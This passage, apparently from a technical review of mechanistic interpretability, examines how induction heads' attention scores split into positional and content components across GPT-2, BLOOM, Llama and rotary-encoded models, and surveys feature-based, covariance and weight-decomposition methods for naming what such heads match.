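Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the trigger, $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $T = 2\ell+3$ is the position of the second trigger. Multiplying this out gives a term for each combination of position and token, so all four kinds of component are present. The position-only term is the shortcut, and the token-only term is induction. Averaging hidden states over these training sequences could not separate the two, because the trigger is always in the same two places and its identity would become part of the position average. Separating them would require texts with the trigger in different places.

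Which solution wins depends on how much $\ell$ varies. The positional signal divides among the different lengths, but the token signal adds up over all of them. Kawata and colleagues compare the two with a ratio, where $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

With a single length, $R$ is 1. With lengths from 3 to 8 equally likely, it is about 0.27. The model provably learns a general induction rule if $R$ is below one threshold and fails on some new sequences if $R$ is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, because more triggers weaken the signal for each one. When the model relied on the shortcut, it often output the token halfway through the sequence. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, with a more gradual transition.

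Repeats in ordinary text occur at many distances, so this result gives a reason to expect content matching in language models. It also shows that one head can combine both solutions. If a head gets 5 points from a token match and 2 from a favoured distance, the content-content component dominates, but the head will still perform worse on repeats at other distances. Finding the dominant component is therefore not enough to rule out the others, but testing the same head on repeats at several distances would show whether they matter.

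Song and colleagues also found that varying the distance between repeats is not enough for a model to learn induction if the repeated material itself lacks variety. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on sequences of 64 tokens, in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice at random places. When the segments came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the model didn't learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorize the segments if the pool was small. Its attention patterns on new sequences did not follow the repeat.

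### Position still matters earlier in the circuit

The content-content map can also obscure induction's dependence on position. Like the source maps, it doesn't show that the previous-token head used position to find the token whose identity it wrote.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) directly shows that the previous-token head in a toy induction model relies on the position encoding in its query. When the researchers left that encoding out, the head's attention to the previous token fell from 1.0 to 0.094, even though the key still had its position encoding.

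Song and colleagues measured the two steps separately in their two-layer model. To isolate position, they gave the first-layer head random tokens, and it still attended to the previous token. To isolate tokens, they passed plain token embeddings through the first head's OV matrix and the second head's QK matrix, then checked how often each token scored highest with itself. They concluded that the first layer specializes in shifting by position and the second in matching tokens. The model's general ability to copy new sequences appeared suddenly around step 2,000, as the two heads' matrices became closely aligned. A one-layer model learned only how common each token was.

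This provides much of the information missing from the maps, but only for a model with two heads. GPT-2 and BLOOM have many layers before their induction heads, and their feed-forward layers can change or combine what earlier heads wrote. A large content-content component in layer 7 could reflect an exact token match, a match over several tokens, or something more abstract.

### What a head's content-content map can hide

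L10H7, the GPT-2 head that suppresses copying, is an example of this ambiguity. *Copy Suppression* found that it attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict. When a random sequence containing AB is repeated, the model is about to predict B at the second A. L10H7 should therefore attend to the first B, as an induction head would, and the content-content component should dominate for both heads.

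The two heads would still do different things. An induction head compares the current token with the token before each key. L10H7 compares the predicted token with the key's own token, and it lowers the logit of B where an induction head raises it. The effect on the logit comes from the OV side, so no map of attention scores can show it. L10H7 is also missing from the ten GPT-2 heads that Song and colleagues selected as induction heads. They kept the heads with high induction scores whose QK matrices best matched the output of previous-token heads. Absence from a list of ten is weak evidence by itself, but we would expect it if L10H7 finds B in a different way.

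For the heads in their case study, Song and Zhong did not alter position or content to see how attention changed. A simple experiment would be to replace the position part of an induction head's query with the position part from elsewhere in the text. If the head matches content, it should still attend to B after this change, and its attention should move only when the content part is replaced.

Later experiments come close to this. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits a head's weight matrices into many small components and labels each one by the tokens that activate it. It examines the attention head L5H5 on a sentence in which "went" follows "John" and "John" then appears again. Two components contributed most to the attention from the second "John" to "went". The query component responded to names, and the key component responded to tokens that followed a name. Removing both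 eliminated the induction pattern.

This supports content matching, but the match is less specific than in the textbook account. Any name would activate the query component, so these two components alone can't explain why the head attends to the token after "John" rather than the token after "Anna". The method found no component for "token after John", possibly only because it used too few components.

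Song and colleagues took the QK matrices of GPT-2's induction heads and found the 50 directions, out of 768, that these matrices used most. They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores. When those heads could use only the 50 directions to compute attention, the model copied random sequences almost as well as before. When the heads could use everything except those directions, accuracy fell sharply. Induction heads were also partly interchangeable, since swapping QK matrices among them did little harm, while replacing the matrices with those of random other heads did a lot. These results show that copying depends on a small shared set of directions, but the directions may still contain positional information, because the researchers chose them from the weights and not from the content part of hidden states.

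### How the two splits compare

The source split and the position-context split divide the same score, so neither is more correct, but they can distinguish different things.

| | Source split | Position-context split |
|---|---|---|
| What a part is | The output of one component | What is typical of a position, or what varies between texts |
| Depends on a sample of texts | No | Yes |
| Number of maps for L5H5 in GPT-2 small | 4,489 | 4, plus the mean |
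| Shows which head wrote the information | Yes | No |
| Finds positional information that a head has rewritten | Only under that head's name | Yes |
| Shows that the previous-token head relies on position | No | Only in a separate map for that head |

Olsson and colleagues tracked the main induction component of the source split during training. This component pairs the token embedding with the previous-token head's output. They measured it by the sum of its eigenvalues, scaled by how closely the earlier head resembled an ideal previous-token head. The position-context split puts the same match in its content-content component, along with every other match between things that vary from text to text. So it could not distinguish a standard induction head from the ones in *Induction in Both Directions*, whose queries and keys both come from first-layer heads.

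The position-context split is better than a source split at showing whether a head uses position. In a deep model, positional information may have passed through a dozen components, and a source split would spread it over as many maps. The position-context split averages over texts, which captures all the positional information that is the same in every text, whichever components it came from.

The two methods can be combined because averaging is linear. One can split each component's output into its own mean, position part and content, and the position parts add up to the position part of the hidden state. In a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, the ten sources become 20 parts on each side and 400 maps, not counting the means. In the worked example, the induction match would be in the map that pairs the token embedding's content with the content written by the previous-token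 head. This map would show both that the match varies with the text and which head supplied the key.

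## Does the split carry over to models that encode position differently?

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, so position is part of the hidden state from the start. Most current language models instead bring in position when they compute attention scores. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as models that do this with rotary encoding. The position-context split divides only hidden states, so in these models it can miss position even when position determines where a head attends.

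### Rotary encoding and ALiBi

Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair, as a vector in a plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. At the standard speeds, given in *Why Any-Order Autoregressive Models Need Two-Stream Attention* (2026), pair $l$, counting from zero, rotates by $\theta_l = 10000^{-2l/d_h}$ radians per token. In a head of dimension 64, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token, and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a circle.

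With $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i R_i)(k_j R_j)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{q_i \, R_{i-j} \, k_j^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Turning two arrows by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so position affects it only through the offset $i-j$. Suppose in one pair the query arrow has length $a$, the key arrow has length $b$, and the query arrow is ahead by an angle $\varphi$ before rotation. The pair then adds $ab\cos((i-j)\theta_l + \varphi)$ to the dot product. The hidden states determine $a$, $b$ and $\varphi$, and the rotation adds $(i-j)\theta_l$ to the angle. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the same score as a sum of cosines and sines of the offset.

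An induction head needs a match to count at any distance, which favours the slow pairs. A match worth 5 in the slowest pair is still worth 4.96 when the tokens are 1,000 positions apart, but in the fastest pair it would fall to −4.95 at a distance of three. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites similar earlier evidence from Gemma-7B, which uses high frequencies for positional heads and low frequencies to carry meaning. It adds that previous studies of induction heads neglected rotary encoding.

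ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty from each score that grows in proportion to the distance between query and key. If the penalty is $c(i-j)$, the $ci$ part is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. This leaves a bonus of $cj$ that favors later keys, like the one that broke ties in the worked example. The bonus does not come from the hidden state, so a full account of a BLOOM head needs an extra map for it.

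### A previous-token head with no position part

A rotary head can attend one token back even if no hidden state contains position information. Suppose the global mean gives every query the same arrow and every key the same arrow. In a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, suppose also that the key arrow starts 1 radian ahead of the query arrow and the score is 6 when they line up. The score is then $6\cos(i-j-1)$, which is highest when the key is one token before the query. The second row of the table adds another pair, which turns half as fast and whose key arrow starts half a radian ahead.

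| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one pair | 3.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | −2.5 | −5.9 | −3.9 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Score from two pairs | 8.5 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 0.7 | −5.5 | −6.4 | −3.1 | −0.2 |

A single pair repeats about every six tokens, so its values at one token back and seven tokens back are nearly the same. With two pairs, the head puts 0.94 of its attention on the previous token.

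This head's whole attention pattern comes from the term with a constant vector on both the query and key sides. In GPT-2, softmax would cancel this term, but in a rotary model it depends on the offset between tokens. Setting the mean to zero, as Song and Zhong did, would erase the pattern.

Trained previous-token heads rely on the rotation. A cosine of the offset peaks at zero, so a head needs sine terms to move its peak one token back. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) measured how much of each head's rotary score comes from these directional terms. That share correlated with how strongly the head attends to the previous token, at +0.53 and +0.42 in two Pythia models and +0.50 in a Llama model. The previous-token heads' scores peaked one token back and oscillated at greater distances, much as in the table.

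The four-component formula still holds exactly if one rotates each part by its token's position before taking dot products. But the mean now needs its own maps, so pairing the mean, position part and content on each side gives nine maps, and softmax cancels none of them in general. The context part on the key side, which didn't matter in GPT-2, can now make a head prefer certain distances in a given text, although it still can't single out a word. A key bias, which also didn't matter in GPT-2, can now affect the pattern if the model adds it before rotating.

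The content-content map also becomes harder to interpret because its values depend on distance as well as content, so a large content-content component no longer shows that a head ignores position. One could test whether a head ignores position by keeping the hidden states fixed and recomputing the scores with the rotation for a different distance. If an induction head matches content only, its score for the right key should barely change.

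### How much position remains in the hidden state

Song and Zhong applied their split to BLOOM and Llama 2 as well as GPT-2. To measure the size of the position part, they made one matrix of hidden states minus the global mean and another of the corresponding position parts, then divided the largest singular value of the second by that of the first. This ratio compares the two matrices only along the direction in which each extends furthest, so a value of 0.84 does not mean that position makes up 84% of a hidden state.

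| Model and text | Position encoding | Relative size of position part | Overlap of position and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | Added vector | 0.84 | 0.051 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | Added vector | 0.76 | 0.039 |
| BLOOM, web text | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| BLOOM, Wikipedia | ALiBi | 0.31 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2, web text | Rotary | 0.14 | 0.190 |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | Rotary | 0.07 | 0.316 |
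| Llama 2, program code | Rotary | 0.21 | 0.189 |

These figures are averages over layers. On web text, the position part in GPT-2 starts at 1.00 in the embeddings and mostly shrinks with depth. In BLOOM it starts at 0.012 and reaches 0.589 in the last layer measured. In Llama 2 it starts at 0.038, which is probably sampling noise because the embeddings contain no position information. It rises to 0.146 one layer later and then hardly changes. Models without position vectors therefore still develop a position part, probably because the causal mask and the position-dependent attention scores affect the heads' outputs.

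The three models also differ in size and training data, so position encoding may not account for the whole difference. The versions used here have 124 million parameters for GPT-2, 560 million for BLOOM and 7 billion for Llama 2.

The near-orthogonality of position and context does not carry over to the two newer models, where the overlap is above the random baseline of about 0.1. It also varies a lot between layers. For Llama 2 on web text, the standard deviation across layers is 0.24, larger than the average of 0.190. The kernel factorisation theorem has two main conditions, a small overlap and a single QK matrix for all distances, and Llama 2 meets neither.

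A few very large activations could explain both the overlap and the flat values in Llama 2. If some tokens in each text have an enormous value along one direction, averaging over texts leaves some of that direction in the position parts, and averaging over positions leaves some of it in the context parts, so the two kinds of part overlap. In the middle layers of Llama 2, nearly all of the position part's squared size does lie along one direction, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Removing the largest activations before averaging would test it directly.

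Song and Zhong drew no component maps for Llama 2, so their evidence that induction heads match content doesn't cover rotary models.

### Measuring a head's use of rotation from its weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, approaches rotary models without using any text. In these models the QK matrix depends on the offset $\Delta = i-j$:

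$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q \, R_\Delta \, W_K^{\mathsf T}$$

At offset zero there is no rotation, so $W_{QK}(0)$ is the ordinary QK matrix. Bento's measure, $\rho$, is the average relative change from this matrix:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert W_{QK}(\Delta) - W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_{QK}(0)\rVert_F^2}$$

$D$ contains the offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, the score doesn't depend on distance at any of these offsets, whatever the hidden states are. For a head of dimension 64 and a context of 2,048 tokens, $\rho$ is about 2.0 in the simplest case if the head uses only the fastest pair, and about 0.008 if it uses only the slowest.

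Induction heads should have a low $\rho$ if they match content at any distance. Bento computed $\rho$ for every head in four models, measured induction scores on repeated random sequences, and compared the two rankings.

| Model | Rank correlation of $\rho$ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
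| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

This is the best evidence here that induction heads in rotary models depend little on distance, which agrees with what the maps showed for GPT-2. It narrows the search for induction heads but doesn't identify them, since the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is still about 300 heads. Bento regards a low $\rho$ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, and a duplicate-token head should have a low value for the same reason. However, a correlation can't establish that a low $\rho$ is necessary.

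Bento also states that $\rho$ measures what a head can do, not what it does on a given text. A head may have a high $\rho$ because of directions that hidden states rarely contain. The measure also counts changes that add the same amount to a whole row of scores, even though softmax cancels them. The work is a workshop abstract and covers only rotary models without biases.

Bento tested one intervention on Mistral-7B, using YaRN, a method that rescales the rotation so that a model can handle longer texts. On 512-token texts, applying YaRN to every head raised perplexity from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92. At 4,096 tokens, perplexity rose from 5.44 to 162.96 with every head changed and to 130.34 with half changed. The smaller increases may reflect only that fewer heads changed, since Bento did not try a random half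 for comparison.

### Separate keys for content and position

Some models make a similar division in their architecture. DeepSeek-V2 introduced multi-head latent attention to reduce the memory that a model needs for past tokens. Each layer compresses the hidden state into a short vector, and all its heads build their values and most of each key from that vector. The remaining part of the key comes directly from the hidden state, and only this part rotates. The score is then a sum of two terms:

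$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\text{content}} \cdot k_j^{\text{content}} + q_i^{\text{rotary}} \, R_{i-j} \, \big(k_j^{\text{rotary}}\big)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This gives two maps without any averaging. However, the labels describe only how the model computes each term. The content term can still use positional information from the hidden state, and the rotary term can respond to content.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this kind on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. The model had 114 million parameters, 24 layers and eight heads per layer. Each key had 48 content numbers and 16 rotary ones, and the compressed vector had 128 numbers.

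To see what the compressed vector contains, S and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read properties from it. In layer 12, classifying whether a token referred to a character was 95.5% accurate, the same as from the full hidden state. Classifying a token's position into one of 16 ranges was 21.7% accurate from the compressed vector and 37.2% from the hidden state. Chance is 6.25%, although they describe 21.7% as near chance. The compression removes much but not all of the positional information, so a large content term doesn't rule out a contribution from position.

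They also found that all five induction heads were in layer 12, while the strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10. They suggest that induction heads tend to form in the same layer because the heads in a layer share one compressed vector. But every layer has its own compressed vector, so it isn't obvious why sharing one should favour a single layer over several.

The finding is also tentative. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25. S and colleagues measured these on 50 ordinary story passages of 64 tokens, not on repeated random sequences, so the scores aren't comparable with the values around 0.9 reported for other models. A different test or cutoff might find induction heads in other layers. They acknowledge that they trained one model once, without comparing it to a standard model of the same size trained on the same data.

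### Comparing a head with its average behaviour

A third method, from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicts what a head would do if it responded only to which tokens are present, then measures how far the head departs from that prediction. The method doesn't split the score, so it works the same way for any position encoding.

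The first step is to run the model on about two million tokens of web text. For each head, let $\bar a_{st}$ be the average attention that a query token $s$ gives to a token $t$ when $t$ is in the context. If each token occurs at most once in a new text, the predicted attention is

$$\hat a_{st} = \frac{\bar a_{st}}{\sum_{t'} \bar a_{st'}}$$

with the sum taken over the tokens in that text. The predicted output is the average of the tokens' usual values, weighted by this attention. The prediction ignores order, so, like a one-layer model without position information, it can't tell BOS A B C A from BOS B A C A. An induction head has to depart from it.

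To rank heads, the method averages the actual and the predicted outputs for each query token over many texts, subtracts what all query tokens have in common, and takes one minus the cosine similarity of the results. In GPT-2 small, three induction heads are in the top twenty of 144 heads, ranking 9th, 15th and 17th. In Gemma-2-2B, a rotary model, the head with the highest induction score (0.94) ranks third of 208, and three others with induction scores of 0.33 to 0.37 are in the top 15. Across all heads in Gemma, the rank correlation between this measure and the induction score is 0.45.

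Five of GPT-2's seven highest-ranked heads, all in its second and third layers, write positional information into the residual stream, mostly in directions other than those of the original position vectors. Removing this information from their output raised the model's loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 for the same operation on other second-layer heads. The position part of a GPT-2 hidden state therefore includes signals that heads have rewritten for later layers to use. *Attention Mean Fields* found no such group of heads in Gemma and attributes this to rotary encoding, which keeps absolute position out of the values. Such rewriting is less necessary in a rotary model, which is consistent with the small position part in Llama 2.

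The method also finds induction heads during training. In Pythia-160m, another rotary model, the ranking did not correlate significantly with induction scores up to step 256. The correlation was 0.37 at step 512, peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed, and then declined as other heads also began to depend on context.

However, a high rank doesn't mean a head is an induction head. The two highest-ranked heads in Gemma have induction scores of 0.00. Previous-token heads rank low in GPT-2 because their departures from the prediction cancel out over many texts. When the method compares outputs on individual occurrences instead of averages, Gemma's strongest induction head drops from third place to 203rd of 208. Ordinary text rarely repeats in the way that activates the head, so on most tokens its output matches what the average predicts.

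## Can one name what an induction head is matching?

The content-content component alone doesn't show whether a head is matching exact tokens, rhymes or names. To name what the head matches, researchers divide the content further into learned directions that they can label one at a time.

### Writing the score in features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. For a hidden state $x$, it computes an activation $z_f \ge 0$ for every direction $d_f$ in the dictionary and adds up the active ones. Training minimises

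$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f, \qquad \text{where } \hat x = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state $\hat x$, the second keeps most activations at zero, and $b$ is a learned constant. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction, called a feature, is most active and give it a label, such as "current token is Paris".

Let $\varepsilon_i = x_i - \hat x_i$ be the reconstruction error at position $i$. Multiplying out the score as before gives

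$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g z_{i,f}\, z_{j,g}\, \frac{d_f W_{QK}\, d_g^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + B_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

Each term of the double sum pairs a query feature $f$ with a key feature $g$. $B_{ij}$ collects the terms that contain the constant $b$ but no error, and $E_{ij}$ collects every term that contains an error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the fraction depends only on weights. One therefore doesn't need to run the model on any text to list the pairs a head would respond to. The activations determine how much each pair counts in a particular text.

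In BOS A B C A, the features would be "current token is A" at the last position and "token after A" at B. Both have an activation of 1 and the fraction is 5, so this pair accounts for the whole score. A dictionary of 10 million features for a real model has 100 trillion possible pairs, but if 100 features are active at each position, only 10,000 pairs contribute to any one score.

The terms add up exactly only because $E_{ij}$ includes whatever the dictionary missed. Losses on the query and key sides also compound. In the simplest case, if the features reproduce 80% of what a head reads from the query state and 80% of what it reads from the key state, the feature pairs explain 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score.

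### Ordinary repeats

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) applied this to GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each attention and feed-forward layer, so every feature also has a known source. Their formula for the score leaves out the error terms.

In their example, "WebM" occurs twice in a text about video formats. At the second "Web", the induction head L5H1 attends to the first "M". The feature pairs that contributed most to this attention score matched a "Web" feature on the query side with a "previous token is Web" feature on the key side. Ge and colleagues then repeated the analysis one step earlier and found that the key feature came mainly from L2H2, apparently a previous-token head. L2H2 attended one token back because of first-layer features that collect information from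 the position embeddings. This recovers the textbook circuit, including the dependence on position, which is missing from the induction head's own maps.

In a larger model, the match can be less exact even when the text repeats word for word. Kamath and colleagues returned to an example that their earlier method could not explain, in which the text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Claude Haiku 3.5 continues with "Sally". The heads that carried this information combined two heuristics: attend to any name, and attend to the name of an aunt or uncle.

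To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the most relevant heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. The researchers suspect they had to alter so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

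The earlier step of the circuit also used content. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally" paired a "first name" feature in the query with a "title preceding a name" feature in the key. But Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis and expect it to matter when a text contains several titles and names.

A second example shows that one head can make two comparisons at once. The text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". One pair of features matched "Mary" with "token after Mary", as in standard induction. Another matched "name of aunt or uncle" with itself. Matches across the pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. The head must therefore compare the two states along at least two directions, because with only one, each query feature would have responded to both key features in the same proportion.

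### Inexact induction

HeadVis, Luger and colleagues' tool for exploring attention heads, displays these feature pairs for any query and key. Its features come from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for several layers. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. Some matched opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", words across languages, or the first items of two lists.

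One middle-layer head matched rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The table compares the features involved with those of literal induction.

| | Literal induction | Rhyming head |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature | Current token is X | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key feature | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
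| Value feature | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Output feature | Say Y | Say a line break |

The OV circuit copies as usual, and only the match is inexact. The same head also does ordinary induction, for example at a repeated "I'm". An induction score doesn't count rhyming matches, so it can be too low for such a head.

The meaning-copying heads also copy inexactly. To find them, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* repeats a random sequence that ends in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers take a head's output at the token just before the second "waxwing" and insert it into a run whose first half contains different tokens. They then measure how much this raises the probability of "ax". A head that raises it is probably carrying the whole word, because "ax" is two tokens ahead.

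In Llama-2-7b, meaning-copying heads tend to attend to the end of the next word, where information about the whole word is more likely to be. Removing them made the model less accurate at translating words and giving synonyms and opposites, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the heads that copy single tokens had the reverse effect. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The meaning-copying heads write representations that do not depend on the language.

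When the patterns a head continues are abstract enough, it is unclear whether "induction head" is still the right name. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns. These heads are in middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example in the prompt. In both respects, they resemble the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt contrast with induction heads.

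### When the labels mislead

A feature pair explains one score in one text, and its labels do not always describe a general rule. Luger and colleagues found a counterexample in an early-layer head that processes years. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. On individual examples, the pairs joined the feature for "1" to the feature for the three digits, which suggested that the head does this for every such year. When the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

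In another head, the labels were too narrow. The head attended to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, where the key feature was "correct answer". It also attended to relevant content in a sentiment task and a dialogue, but the active features were entirely different. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for features that ended up nearby. They found other features for relevant content, although these were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the hidden state. The head may therefore have a single rule that gets a different pair of labels in each kind of text. The same test for the years found only features about years.

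The head that attended from "Ivory" to "a" has an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. These labels identify the two countries but not the relation between them. To study it, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The weights fit this behaviour. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector had a cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

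The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones, so a single match can turn into many feature pairs even though the model hasn't changed.

### Contrastive covariance

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* needs no dictionary. The researchers choose a property, collect query-key pairs in which it matches and pairs in which it does not, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then subtract the average products:

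$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\mathsf T} k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\mathsf T} k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Each product $q^{\mathsf T}k$ is a matrix containing the product of every query entry with every key entry. Whatever is common to both sets cancels in the difference $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in queries and keys that carry the property, and the number of large singular values shows how many such directions there are.

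Suppose the worked example's head sees only A, B and C as matching tokens, all equally often. Leaving aside the factor of 10 in its queries, the average for matching pairs has 1/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the average for other pairs has 0 on the diagonal and 1/6 elsewhere. The difference is

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & -1/6 & -1/6 \\ -1/6 & 1/3 & -1/6 \\ -1/6 & -1/6 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

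This matrix has two non-zero singular values, both 1/2. With $n$ tokens there would be $n-1$ non-zero singular values, so an ideal token match can't be reduced to a short list of directions. The method works best for properties that need only a few directions.

The first test of the method used single heads trained to retrieve an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the right number of directions for each property when the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, it compressed the two properties together, and the count was wrong.

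Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each corresponded to one direction. Swapping two keys' components along these five directions moved only part of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, so the head must also use something else.

Another set of prompts, closer to induction, lists nine objects in labelled boxes and ends with a question such as which box holds the jam. A head can find the label by the object's name, which resembles an induction match, or by the object's position in the list. It usually took 9 or 10 directions to represent the name and 2 or 3 to represent the position. The number of directions did not seem to depend on how many objects the prompts contained, so these heads apparently don't give each name its own direction as the worked example does.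 Changing both sets of directions moved most of the attention, while changing random directions had a negligible effect.

The same directions divide a score into a part for order, a part for name and a remainder. The three parts add up exactly to the score, but any overlap between the first two is counted in whichever one the researchers remove first. The paper doesn't test induction heads, but one could apply the method to them by comparing keys that follow a copy of the current token with keys at the same distances that follow some other token.

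### Singular vectors

A third approach takes its directions from a head's own matrices. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied the singular value decomposition to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to the model's feed-forward layers. They wanted to find separate functions inside one head, whereas Merullo and colleagues studied communication between heads. A QK matrix gives 64 pairs of directions, and when biases are included in the matrix, the score is exactly the sum of the contributions from all the pairs.

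To find out which directions matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues gave each one a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights to keep the model's predictions the same while pushing as many weights as possible towards zero. When choosing the right name in a sentence, they kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. On a task about comparing numbers, they kept about 5%, but the altered model's exact-match score was only 0.33. Directions chosen by size or at random reproduced the model's predictions less well than those chosen by the trained weights.

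Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions in L9H6, a head that copies names. The first separates names from actions, with average values of 3.52 and −4.44. The second responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention, and the third responds to the first token of the text. These labels come from looking at activations. They acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match separate functions and have not established what each direction causes.

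*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some evidence that features line up with singular vectors. If they do, a few directions should be enough to account for a head's attention, and the paper finds this in toy models, GPT-2 and Pythia. But a few directions could also be enough for other reasons, so the finding doesn't prove alignment.

For exact induction, alignment is doubtful even in principle. The QK matrix in the worked example matches all four tokens with equal strength, so its four non-zero singular values are equal. Any four perpendicular directions in the token slot are equally valid singular vectors, so the direction for A need not be one of them. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, so a head of dimension 64 can have at most 64 of them for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

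### Splitting the weights into learned parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also split the weights, but their parts don't have to be perpendicular or belong to one head. They decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each part of a weight matrix reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. With primes for the parts of the key matrix, the score in a given head is

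$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_c \sum_{c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c\, R_{i-j}\, u_{c'}'^{\,\mathsf T}\big)\,(x_j \cdot v'_{c'})$$

The first bracket measures how active the query part is, and the last measures how active the key part is. The middle one gives the strength of their interaction, which depends on the distance $i-j$ because the model uses rotary encoding. A layer's query matrix holds the matrices of all its heads side by side, so a single part can span several heads, and each head uses its own section of $u_c$.

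The parts, plus a leftover term, must add up to the original weights. Training is also designed to minimize the number of parts marked as necessary on each input. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, must change the output little, and training enforces this by searching for the most damaging combinations. This discourages needlessly narrow parts. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

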